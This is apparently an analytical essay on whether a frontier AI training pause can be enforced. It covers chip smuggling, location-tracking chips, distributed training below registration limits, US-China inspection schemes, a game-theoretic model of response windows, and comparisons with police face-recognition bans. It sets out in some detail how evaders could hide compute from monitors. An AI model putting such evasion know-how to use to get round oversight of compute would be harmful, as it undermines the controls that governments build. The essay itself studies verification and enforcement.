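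Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, a gap of about 50,000. An authority enforcing a pause could make the same comparison between purchases and chips on the premises. US officials were much slower to act on the case. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, on 23 November 2026. By then the company had been in the news for weeks, because US officials suspected a former executive of spying for China and Nvidia's chief executive had admitted to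 an affair with her.

### Whether smuggled chips are enough

Training a model to match Grok 4 in 100 days takes about 145,000 H100s. The low end of Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for two such runs at once, and the middle estimate would be enough for four. Smuggling on the scale of recent years could therefore supply a frontier run if one organisation obtained a large share of the chips.

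Most buyers seem to get far fewer chips. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. At 40% of their peak speed, 300 H100s would take 96 days to reach MIRI's ban threshold, and 2,000 would take 145 days to reach the House bill's limit. Such buyers could break a strict pause, but they would not catch up with the frontier. A customer of one of the large smuggling schemes might be an exception. If all the chips in the Supermicro case had gone to one owner, that owner would have had almost enough to train Grok 4.

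These figures come from a period when Nvidia sold millions of chips a year to thousands of customers. Smuggling should get much harder if a pause stops factories from shipping chips outside a monitored system. But the chips already smuggled into China would remain there. Inspectors could not find them in any seller's list of Chinese customers, so somebody would have to declare them or report their location.

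### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By 4 December, the lawmakers negotiating the annual defence bill had agreed to include it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

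A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply have covered at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the delay could come from a busy network rather than distance. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine near the server could answer in its place.

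An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track the location of its chips for government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although the software has not yet been tested against determined smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that building location checks into chips gives attackers a new way to break in.

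Location checks would have exposed many of the chips in these cases if the checks had kept working after the chips reached China. They would not expose remote access, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would correctly report that it is in Malaysia. They would also do little about older chips already smuggled, for which informants may be more useful. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to set up a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026).

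### Training split across sites

Satellites can find a large data centre, so an evader with enough chips to train a frontier model might spread them across hundreds of small ones. Until recently, the links between the sites would have been too slow for training.

When several groups of chips train one model, each group works on different data and calculates its own corrections to the parameters. In the standard method the groups combine their corrections after every step, so that they all continue with the same model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each group has to send about 200 gigabytes. Over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, this takes:

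200 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Sending data alone would take five years in a run of 100,000 steps. Links inside a data centre are hundreds or thousands of times faster.

Researchers have since found that the groups do not need to combine their work after every step. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which has the groups combine their work about 500 times less often. That would cut the five years in the example to less than four days. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result can be somewhat worse for the same amount of computing.

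People have tried this in public. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect led the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the rule of thumb, that took:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

INTELLECT-1 used more training compute than the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report, but only 6% of the draft's ban threshold and about one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Other groups have since announced larger runs. INTELLECT-1 shows that training can be split across sites over ordinary distances, but not that this would work at the frontier.

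MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the threat that distributed training poses to MIRI's own draft treaty. The draft already forbade training across linked groups of chips that were each below its registration limit of 16 H100s. But if inspectors found one such group, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. To estimate how well a hidden network could train, MIRI built a simulator from published experiments and extrapolated the results to sizes nobody has tried.

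MIRI then added a memory limit to the draft, so a group also has to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. An owner could previously have kept about 50 A100s, an older chip, without registering, because each has about a third of an H100's computing power. The new limit allows only 16 A100s if they have 80 gigabytes of memory each, the same as an H100. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

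Technicians would have to set up and maintain the tens of thousands of sites in such a network. MIRI thinks that some technicians would report it, or that an inspection of one site would lead to others. It concludes that an evader is highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

The number of people involved makes this convincing for a frontier run. Suppose 1,000 technicians know enough to report the network and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is:

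1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

With ten technicians it would be only 5%. An evader who only wanted to exceed MIRI's ban threshold within 90 days would need far fewer people, because 20 unregistered groups would be enough if the slow links caused no loss of efficiency. MIRI's conclusion therefore holds much better for a secret frontier model than for a secret breach of the treaty's own limit. MIRI, which produced the study, also wrote the treaty, and it had not yet published the full report in April. An independent group should check the simulator before governments rely on it.

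### Compared with a borrowed search

A ByteDance engineer who trains a model in Malaysia is acting much like the Austin detective who emailed a photograph to the police in Leander. Both get results from machines supplied by someone outside the rule's reach, so neither violates a ban that covers only what happens on the premises.

A large training run leaves investigators much more evidence than a phone call between two police officers or the detective's search, which cost him nothing and left little more than an email. Training at the House bill's limit takes weeks and about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The data centre also keeps contracts, invoices and power bills. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule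 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

BIS can threaten to cut off a foreign data centre's supply of chips, a kind of power Austin doesn't have over Leander. Its rule also covers data centre customers who train models for a Chinese company, so the company cannot avoid the rule by hiring a local firm to do the training (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Such training is the equivalent of a search Leander runs at Austin's request.

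Austin's other approach was to forbid its staff to use the results. A country with a training pause could likewise forbid anyone to deploy a model trained abroad above the threshold. This would work fairly well against a company that wanted to sell the model, because the company would have to offer it openly and would lose the market if a regulator blocked it. The European Commission already has the power to do this.

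It is difficult to prove where a model came from, because its parameters contain no reliable record of where it was trained or how much training it received. A regulator could instead require the company to prove that the training was lawful by showing its logs and chip contracts. That would be a reasonable demand on a large developer, but much harder for a hospital to meet if it used a free model published by a foreign company. Exempting such models would let a developer publish its own model abroad and then use it at home.

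A ban on deployment would also miss models that a company uses only internally. A developer could train a model in Malaysia and use it only to help its researchers design the next one, much as police can use a face match as a lead without mentioning it in court. The rule would have to cover internal use, and to detect violations, a regulator would need access to the company's computers or an employee willing to report them.

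American law has recently moved away from controlling AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced models. BIS never enforced that restriction, and the November 2026 rule removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The new rule focuses on chips, which are easier to count than copies of a model.

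## Verification between rival states and the response to a breach

The American government can threaten a Malaysian data centre with the loss of its chips without China's agreement. It has no such power over data centres inside China, so a pause that covers both countries needs the Chinese government's consent. A promise from one government to stop its best developers is unlikely to persuade the other to do the same. Both might be better off if both stopped, but each would benefit more if only its rival stopped.

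*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) argues that rival states may lose a deal they both want unless each can check the other's compliance. Several governments already make developers report on their own models, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that such reports do not replace outside oversight.

Proving compliance is difficult mainly because it can reveal secrets. To show that a data centre is doing no forbidden training, a country has to let somebody learn what the centre is doing instead, which may be breaking codes for an intelligence agency or running a model whose design the rival would like to copy. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Compliance is also harder to prove than a breach, because evidence of one forbidden run is enough to show that a country has cheated,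 while honest logs from declared sites cannot rule out an undeclared one.

### Watching from outside

A state can spy on a rival without its permission. Besides satellite pictures, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists intercepted communications, informants, and financial records that show someone renting chips or hiring researchers. Nuclear arms treaties from the 1970s onwards explicitly allowed each side to watch the other in such ways and forbade interference. A treaty on AI could include the same terms.

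These methods show in broad terms what a rival is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power stations, but they do not reliably show what the chips are calculating. A government that learns of a secret training run from an informant may also be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the informant, which makes it hard to persuade other countries to act.

### Inspecting the data centre

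An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Under the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, data centres would therefore install hardware built only for verification, and the two countries would set up a separate data centre that both had checked and both trusted.

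That shared data centre would give inspectors a trusted place to re-run work, which they now lack. It would use a technique that Lawfare describes, in which one country runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the right data. For example, a Chinese company could submit the records of a job that inspectors had picked at random. The data centre would repeat part of the job, and the American inspectors would learn only whether the results matched.

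In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. The Oxford researchers think this is possible today only for less sensitive work at a limited scale. For the most sensitive computations, they think governments would first have to invest heavily in secure data centres.

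Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can easily split training across many sites, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty covers even secret military uses of AI. They expect verification of AI in weapons to be limited even after those five years.

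Chinese and Western researchers have since taken up the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers are cautious about how ready these are, and say that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

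### Inspectors inside the company

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, think that governments need not wait for new verification tools. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question staff and walk through the data centres.

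Most of the evidence already exists, they argue, because companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each was for, then use AI to search the rest. This would let inspectors enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI systems may work on research unsupervised or a list of subjects in which companies may still improve their models.

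The inspections would probably help whichever country was behind, because a Chinese inspector at OpenAI, for example, would learn how to build OpenAI's models. Choussat and Khoja argue that a determined state can steal these secrets anyway, by bribing employees or breaking into networks. This is a fair point about any single secret, but an inspector would lawfully read everything, every day, while a spy gets only what he can reach and may get caught.

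Harack and colleagues say "not yet" because they are looking for checks that states would accept while keeping their secrets. Choussat and Khoja say "now" because they assume that a frightened government would give up many of its secrets.

| | Needs the rival's consent | What it can show | What it gives away | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence from outside** | No | Large sites, chip purchases, recruitment | Little | What the chips compute |
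| **Inspection of data centres** | Yes | Number of chips and, with special tools, the kind of work | Depends on the tools | Undeclared sites |
| **Whole-lab inspection** | Yes | The purpose of experiments and training runs | Code, methods and plans | Undeclared sites, and work kept off company systems |

Neither kind of inspection finds undeclared laboratories. To find those, Choussat and Khoja rely on sales records from chip makers, satellite images and electricity data. They therefore depend on the search for hidden sites, which is the weakest part of chip monitoring.

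### What became of warhead inspections

Choussat and Khoja cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. In the START treaty, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the number of missiles and aircraft that could deliver nuclear weapons. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand.

START was to last 15 years, and two later treaties replaced it (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The second, New START, had a ten-year term, which the United States and Russia extended by five years a month before it ran out. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty has since expired. Years of practice in counting warheads did not keep the treaty in force once one party no longer wanted to take part.

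Inspectors of missile bases also had an easier task than AI inspectors would. Counting warheads reveals little about how to build one, and a missile cannot be converted to another use overnight. An AI chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model within minutes. An inspector may have to read the owner's confidential code to find out which it is doing.

### Checking limits on research

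The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Research is harder to inspect because much of it needs very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the draft treaty's limit for unregistered chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

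Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips. Scher's most promising suggestion uses this need by having inspectors review the code of training runs on declared chips for methods that nobody had used before. A secret team might still discover a better algorithm in an office, but using it in a large declared data centre would expose the team.

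Scher lists 28 measures. For example, companies could register their research plans in advance, and AI tools could screen their code and show inspectors only suspicious passages. At least five employees from different departments could also sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. Such statements would cost little but would not stop a competent cheat.

Scher relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to expose undeclared projects. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects as a result of their tips, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who informs on a secret government laboratory risks far more than a career, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

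Informants become less useful as AI systems take over the research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people could report it. Scher thinks this makes secret data centres the hardest problem, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research. He also warns that governments could abuse some of the measures. A state allowed to search researchers' homes and monitor their computers for forbidden algorithms could use the same powers against its critics.

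### How long a rival has to respond

Detecting a breakout, a secret or open advance by one party during a pause, is useful only if the other party still has time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models that time mathematically. The model's inputs are assumptions from a scenario, several of them taken from the AI Futures Project, and not measurements of the United States or China.

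The model has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes, so it needs more than six months to catch up. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

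Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If u is 3.9, the right-hand side is about 2, and a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months before the follower catches up. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the share of the follower's initial progress that must come from diffusion, which is 81% in the full model.

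Both countries stop improving their models during the pause but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up with the leader's paused models sooner. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Gan treats the catch-up time, minus any delay in responding, as the response window.

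He then asks whether the countries would want to comply. Each outcome gets a score that combines the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the country's share of control over the future, and its costs:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **The country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both countries pause, for example, each has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Survival is worth 1 and half the control over the future is worth 2, so each country scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, minus costs of 0.2, for a total of 2.5. Without monitoring, each country scores higher by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and score 1.0.

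Monitoring changes this if a cheat stands a good enough chance of getting caught in time. A cheat whose rival responds in time falls back to 1.0, and one who succeeds gets 3.2. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating does not pay when:

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5, so p ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32%

With a shorter window, monitoring must be more intensive to reach the 32% chance of a finding. Gan measures intensity as m, the average number of findings per month if a country is cheating. The chance of at least one finding within w months is then 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383.

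Monitoring also costs each country 27 × m on the same scale. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5, which limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The shortest window in which enough monitoring is still affordable is therefore:

0.383 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.89 months

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Score for pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
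|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than cooperation is worth, so the two countries would no longer agree to it.

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, where the model stops because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up. If the cost doubles, the countries need a window of almost 14 months from the start but have only 12, so they never reach an agreement. With a one-month delay in responding, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If the two countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

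A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement could start. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, but the time China would need to catch up with a paused United States depends just as much on how Chinese companies make progress. They would take longer if they mostly copy American methods than if they rely on their own research.

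Whole-lab inspection might lower the cost of monitoring, which lengthens cooperation, but each side would also learn the other's methods. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so inspections that speed up this learning would shorten that time. The model's monitoring cost does not include the harm from lost secrets.

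### How far to trust the model

Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and nobody has measured what a unit of monitoring would cost, so the date of 18.9 months is an illustration. The mechanism behind it is more persuasive, because it depends only on chips continuing to accumulate while the frontier stands still. The window would stop shrinking in this model if a pause also stopped the growth of computing power, as a halt to the production of training chips would in time.

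The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. A temporary lead may be worth having, for instance in a military crisis, but if only reaching the most advanced AI first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

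Deterrence here is also weaker than the word suggests. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but 68% of attempts would succeed. Even if each country spent its whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, attempts at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time:

e^(−0.0556 × 12) ≈ 51%

A government that considered a single successful breakout a disaster would not accept those odds.

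### From a demand for inspection to force

Suppose American intelligence reports an undeclared data centre in western China. The mildest response is to demand an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. A pause treaty might make such demands less insulting by having an international judge, whom the host country had accepted beforehand, approve each search. Arguments over access would still use up part of the time available to respond.

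If China refused, or inspectors found a forbidden training run, sanctions would be the next step. Treaties usually rely on sanctions or the United Nations Security Council to punish violations, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution. Finke therefore expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that needs to trade with others, and he is unsure whether a state with very advanced AI would still need to trade.

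Cutting off chips is a stronger response because the supply chain is so narrow, but it doesn't affect chips the violator already has. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time by only 1.3 months. The United States has also already used part of this leverage, since it restricts chip sales to China.

The injured country can also resume its own training, as it does in Gan's model. This requires no one's permission and directly reduces the violator's advantage, but it ends the pause for both countries.

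The last resort is to stop the violator's training. Choussat and Khoja mention cyberattacks that corrupt training data or damage chips, and sabotage of chip suppliers. A state could also bomb a data centre. Between two nuclear powers, this could start a war worse than the breach.

A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and carrying out the stronger threats here would also hurt the country that made them. Even the threat to resume training can have this problem. With the scores above, the injured country gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so its rival should believe the threat. But Gan also tried the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would rather wait than race, even after discovering that its rival had cheated. Its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety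 research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation is then viable only until month 10.4.

A government that fears AI enough to want a long pause may therefore be the one least able to make a believable threat to end it. Less fear makes the threat more believable but also makes the pause worth less. When Gan lowers the assumed chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe from 75% to 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries would pay the original cost of monitoring only during the first few days.

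Some researchers have suggested a less risky way to respond to a breach, in which each country holds a digital key that the other's AI chips need to keep working. Withholding a key is much less dangerous than a race or an air strike, so the threat is easier to believe. But each government would be giving its rival the power to disrupt its economy, and Finke does not count on anyone building such a system.

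### Countries outside the pause

Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign a limit on training compute and that some less capable states stay out. Because the signatories would see unrestricted AI as a danger to everyone, he expects them to press those states to join.

The signatories would also need Taiwan and South Korea to help with enforcement. These countries make most advanced AI chips and the memory they need, but neither is a NATO member. Their cooperation would make it hard for an outsider to buy enough chips for a frontier training run while the signatories held back.

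Finke estimates how quickly a non-signatory could become a threat by assuming it already has enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends letting signatories withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

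A withdrawal clause also lets a signatory leave lawfully for other reasons, as the United States did in 2002 when it left a treaty that limited missile defences. An open withdrawal is still less dangerous than a secret breach, because the other parties learn of it in advance and can prepare to restart training. Finke would omit the clause if every state able to develop frontier AI signed.

### Ending a pause

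None of the eight treaties or treaty groups that Finke studied contains a condition for ending its limits once its purpose is achieved. A training pause needs such a condition because most of its supporters want AI development to continue once it is safe.

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the pause preparing to race when it ends. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments may not let it decide for them. The signatories could also wait until existing AI systems had caused no serious harm for some time. However, someone who wanted to prolong the pause could stage an incident, and a safe record with today's models would be weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

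Finke recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the pause, they could extend it by two years or let it lapse. Under Gan's original assumptions, however, the two countries would stop paying for monitoring after about 19 months. A five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in chips, or governments that value the pause more than Gan assumes.

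### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. Their dialogue dates to the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

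The United States and China confirmed their AI dialogue at their next summit, in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange would take place by November. The two official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical. In each, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

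US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a third meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, in Shenzhen the following week, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A fourth meeting was due in Miami in December.

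None of these announced plans limits training or lets either country inspect the other. The incident channel could still help under a later pause, because a government that saw something suspicious could use it to ask for an explanation before making an accusation. Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

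## Arguments about which ban is easier to enforce

A ban on government use of AI is clearly easier to adopt than a pause on frontier training. About 20 governments within the United States bar their police from using face recognition, while the United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI. But being easier to adopt does not make a use ban easier to enforce. There are arguments that the use ban would be easier to enforce if both rules were in force, and at least one argument that the pause would be.

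### Control over staff and budgets

A city can give orders to its police and refuse to pay for their software. Nobody seems to have published the argument from this fact step by step, but a reconstruction would run:

1. A government controls the staff who would use a banned system and the budget that would pay for it.
2. That control is enough to stop the use.
3. A training pause has to stop companies, over which a government has less control, and foreign states, over which it has almost none.

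Therefore a use ban is easier to enforce. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, holds a view close to the third premise. He is much more optimistic about regulating AI companies at home than about restraining rival states, because no institution has the authority over states that a government has over companies.

A city's budget matters only if the city pays for the technology, which weakens the first premise. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to issue local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. A city council would then have no purchase to refuse. It could still order its officers not to use the app, so enforcement would depend on its control over staff.

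Borrowed searches are the main evidence that such control is not enough. Officers needed no city software or contract for San Francisco's five known searches or Austin's 13. Austin's council had the right to command its officers but no way of knowing whether they obeyed, and the searches went on for 20 months before a newspaper told the public.

A defender of the argument can reply that a city should also regulate requests, by requiring written approval and a log entry whenever an officer asks an outsider for a search. New York's police department, which may use face recognition within limits, shows how this might work. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, a city watchdog found 98 approved requests for outside searches in the department's logs for October 2023 to October 2025, all sent to Customs and Border Protection, a federal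 agency.

But the New York approvals did not follow the department's policy, and the records contained no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. In another case, an investigator got a Fire Department official to run a Clearview search on a pro-Palestinian demonstrator. That search cannot be among the 98, which went through the border agency. A log misses officers who bypass the procedure, though the auditable records the watchdog recommended for searches through outside agencies might catch some of them.

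Logging is harder where searches are common. British police make more than 300,000 facial recognition searches a year with stored pictures, and inspectors found their record-keeping inconsistent, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A ban makes auditing easier because the log should be almost empty and every entry needs an explanation.

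Police forces in cities without a ban offer a rough comparison for judging how much a ban reduces face recognition searches. New York's police ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025. San Francisco has about a tenth as many people, so the same rate there would mean about 2,600 a year. Detroit, which is somewhat smaller than San Francisco, ran only 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. San Francisco's five known searches came in the first four years of its ban. Even if the true number were 20 times higher, the city would have averaged 25 a year, a quarter of Detroit's figure.

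So control over staff probably stops most searches, but this was easy in San Francisco, where the police had never relied on face recognition. TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* reported that they had only tested it, between 2013 and 2017, and were not using it when the ban passed. Detroit's police did rely on it, and they cut their searches to nine in 2025 under stricter rules, without a ban. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the argument, that a government can stop most of its own use, at least when its staff can manage without the system.

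### Chips that are hard to hide

The opposing argument starts from what a violator needs:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, running for months.
2. Chips in such numbers are scarce and hard to hide.
3. A face search takes one query, on a machine that may belong to somebody else.
4. A rule is easier to enforce when breaking it takes something scarce and visible.

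Therefore a training pause is easier to enforce. The three Berkeley professors who proposed the hardwired pause accept the first two premises and conclude in Mint that a pause would be feasible and sustainable. They do not compare it with a ban on face searches, so the comparison is a reconstruction.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two leaders of MIRI, argues that large data centres are hard to hide. Each chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city and needs large transmission lines. The professors add that an evader would have to convince the world for a long time that all those chips were doing something other than training, such as serving customers.

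Visibility fails below a certain size. The professors concede that nobody may be able to detect a small model in training on a single computer, and satellites become unreliable below about 10,000 chips. How much this matters depends on where the pause sets its limit. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty in three days. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would forbid training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in their comparison of proposals. At 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, the same site would need:

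10²⁷ ÷ (3.5 × 10²³) ≈ 2,900 days, or almost eight years

The argument is therefore convincing for a loose limit that forbids only training runs too large to hide for long, but much weaker for MIRI's limit, which is a thousand times lower.

Better algorithms shorten the eight years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After one year of such progress, the hidden site could match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today in about two years and eight months at the slow rate, or in 48 days at the fast one. That range is too wide to say how long visibility would last. Carlsmith uses a rate near the slow end, with the compute needed halving every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a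 hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks that a large coalition could enforce a pause for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

The argument also describes a system that no government has run. Barnett, who works at MIRI and wants such a system, says chip monitoring has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand attacks by a state. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, but warn that these may stop enforcement before the technical limits do.

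Export controls are the best reply to this, because officials have spent four years trying to keep the same chips from determined buyers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers got about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China. If the other 97% stayed out of smugglers' hands without China's help, scarcity does seem to make enforcement easier. But export controls only test whether a government can restrict where chips go, not whether inspectors can tell what a declared chip is doing or whether a rival would let them in. The smuggled 3% would also be enough for several frontier training runs if one organisation controlled it all.

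### How much failure each ban can stand

That 3% would be an excellent result for a ban on face searches and might be a disastrous one for a pause. This suggests another argument, also a reconstruction:

1. The harm from face searches is roughly proportional to their number, so if 95% of searches stop, about 95% of the harm from searches stops.
2. A single breach of a pause could cause most of the harm that the pause was meant to prevent.
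3. No authority prevents every breach.

Therefore, an authority can enforce a use ban well enough with methods that would be inadequate for a pause, even if breaches of a pause were rarer and easier to detect.

Suppose that ten companies or states could each break a pause, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

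Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the compute needed for a breach falls, more parties become able to break an agreement. If 30 parties each have an independent 5% chance of breaching, the chance of at least one breach is 79%. To bring this down to 5%, the authority would have to cut each party's chance to about 0.17%.

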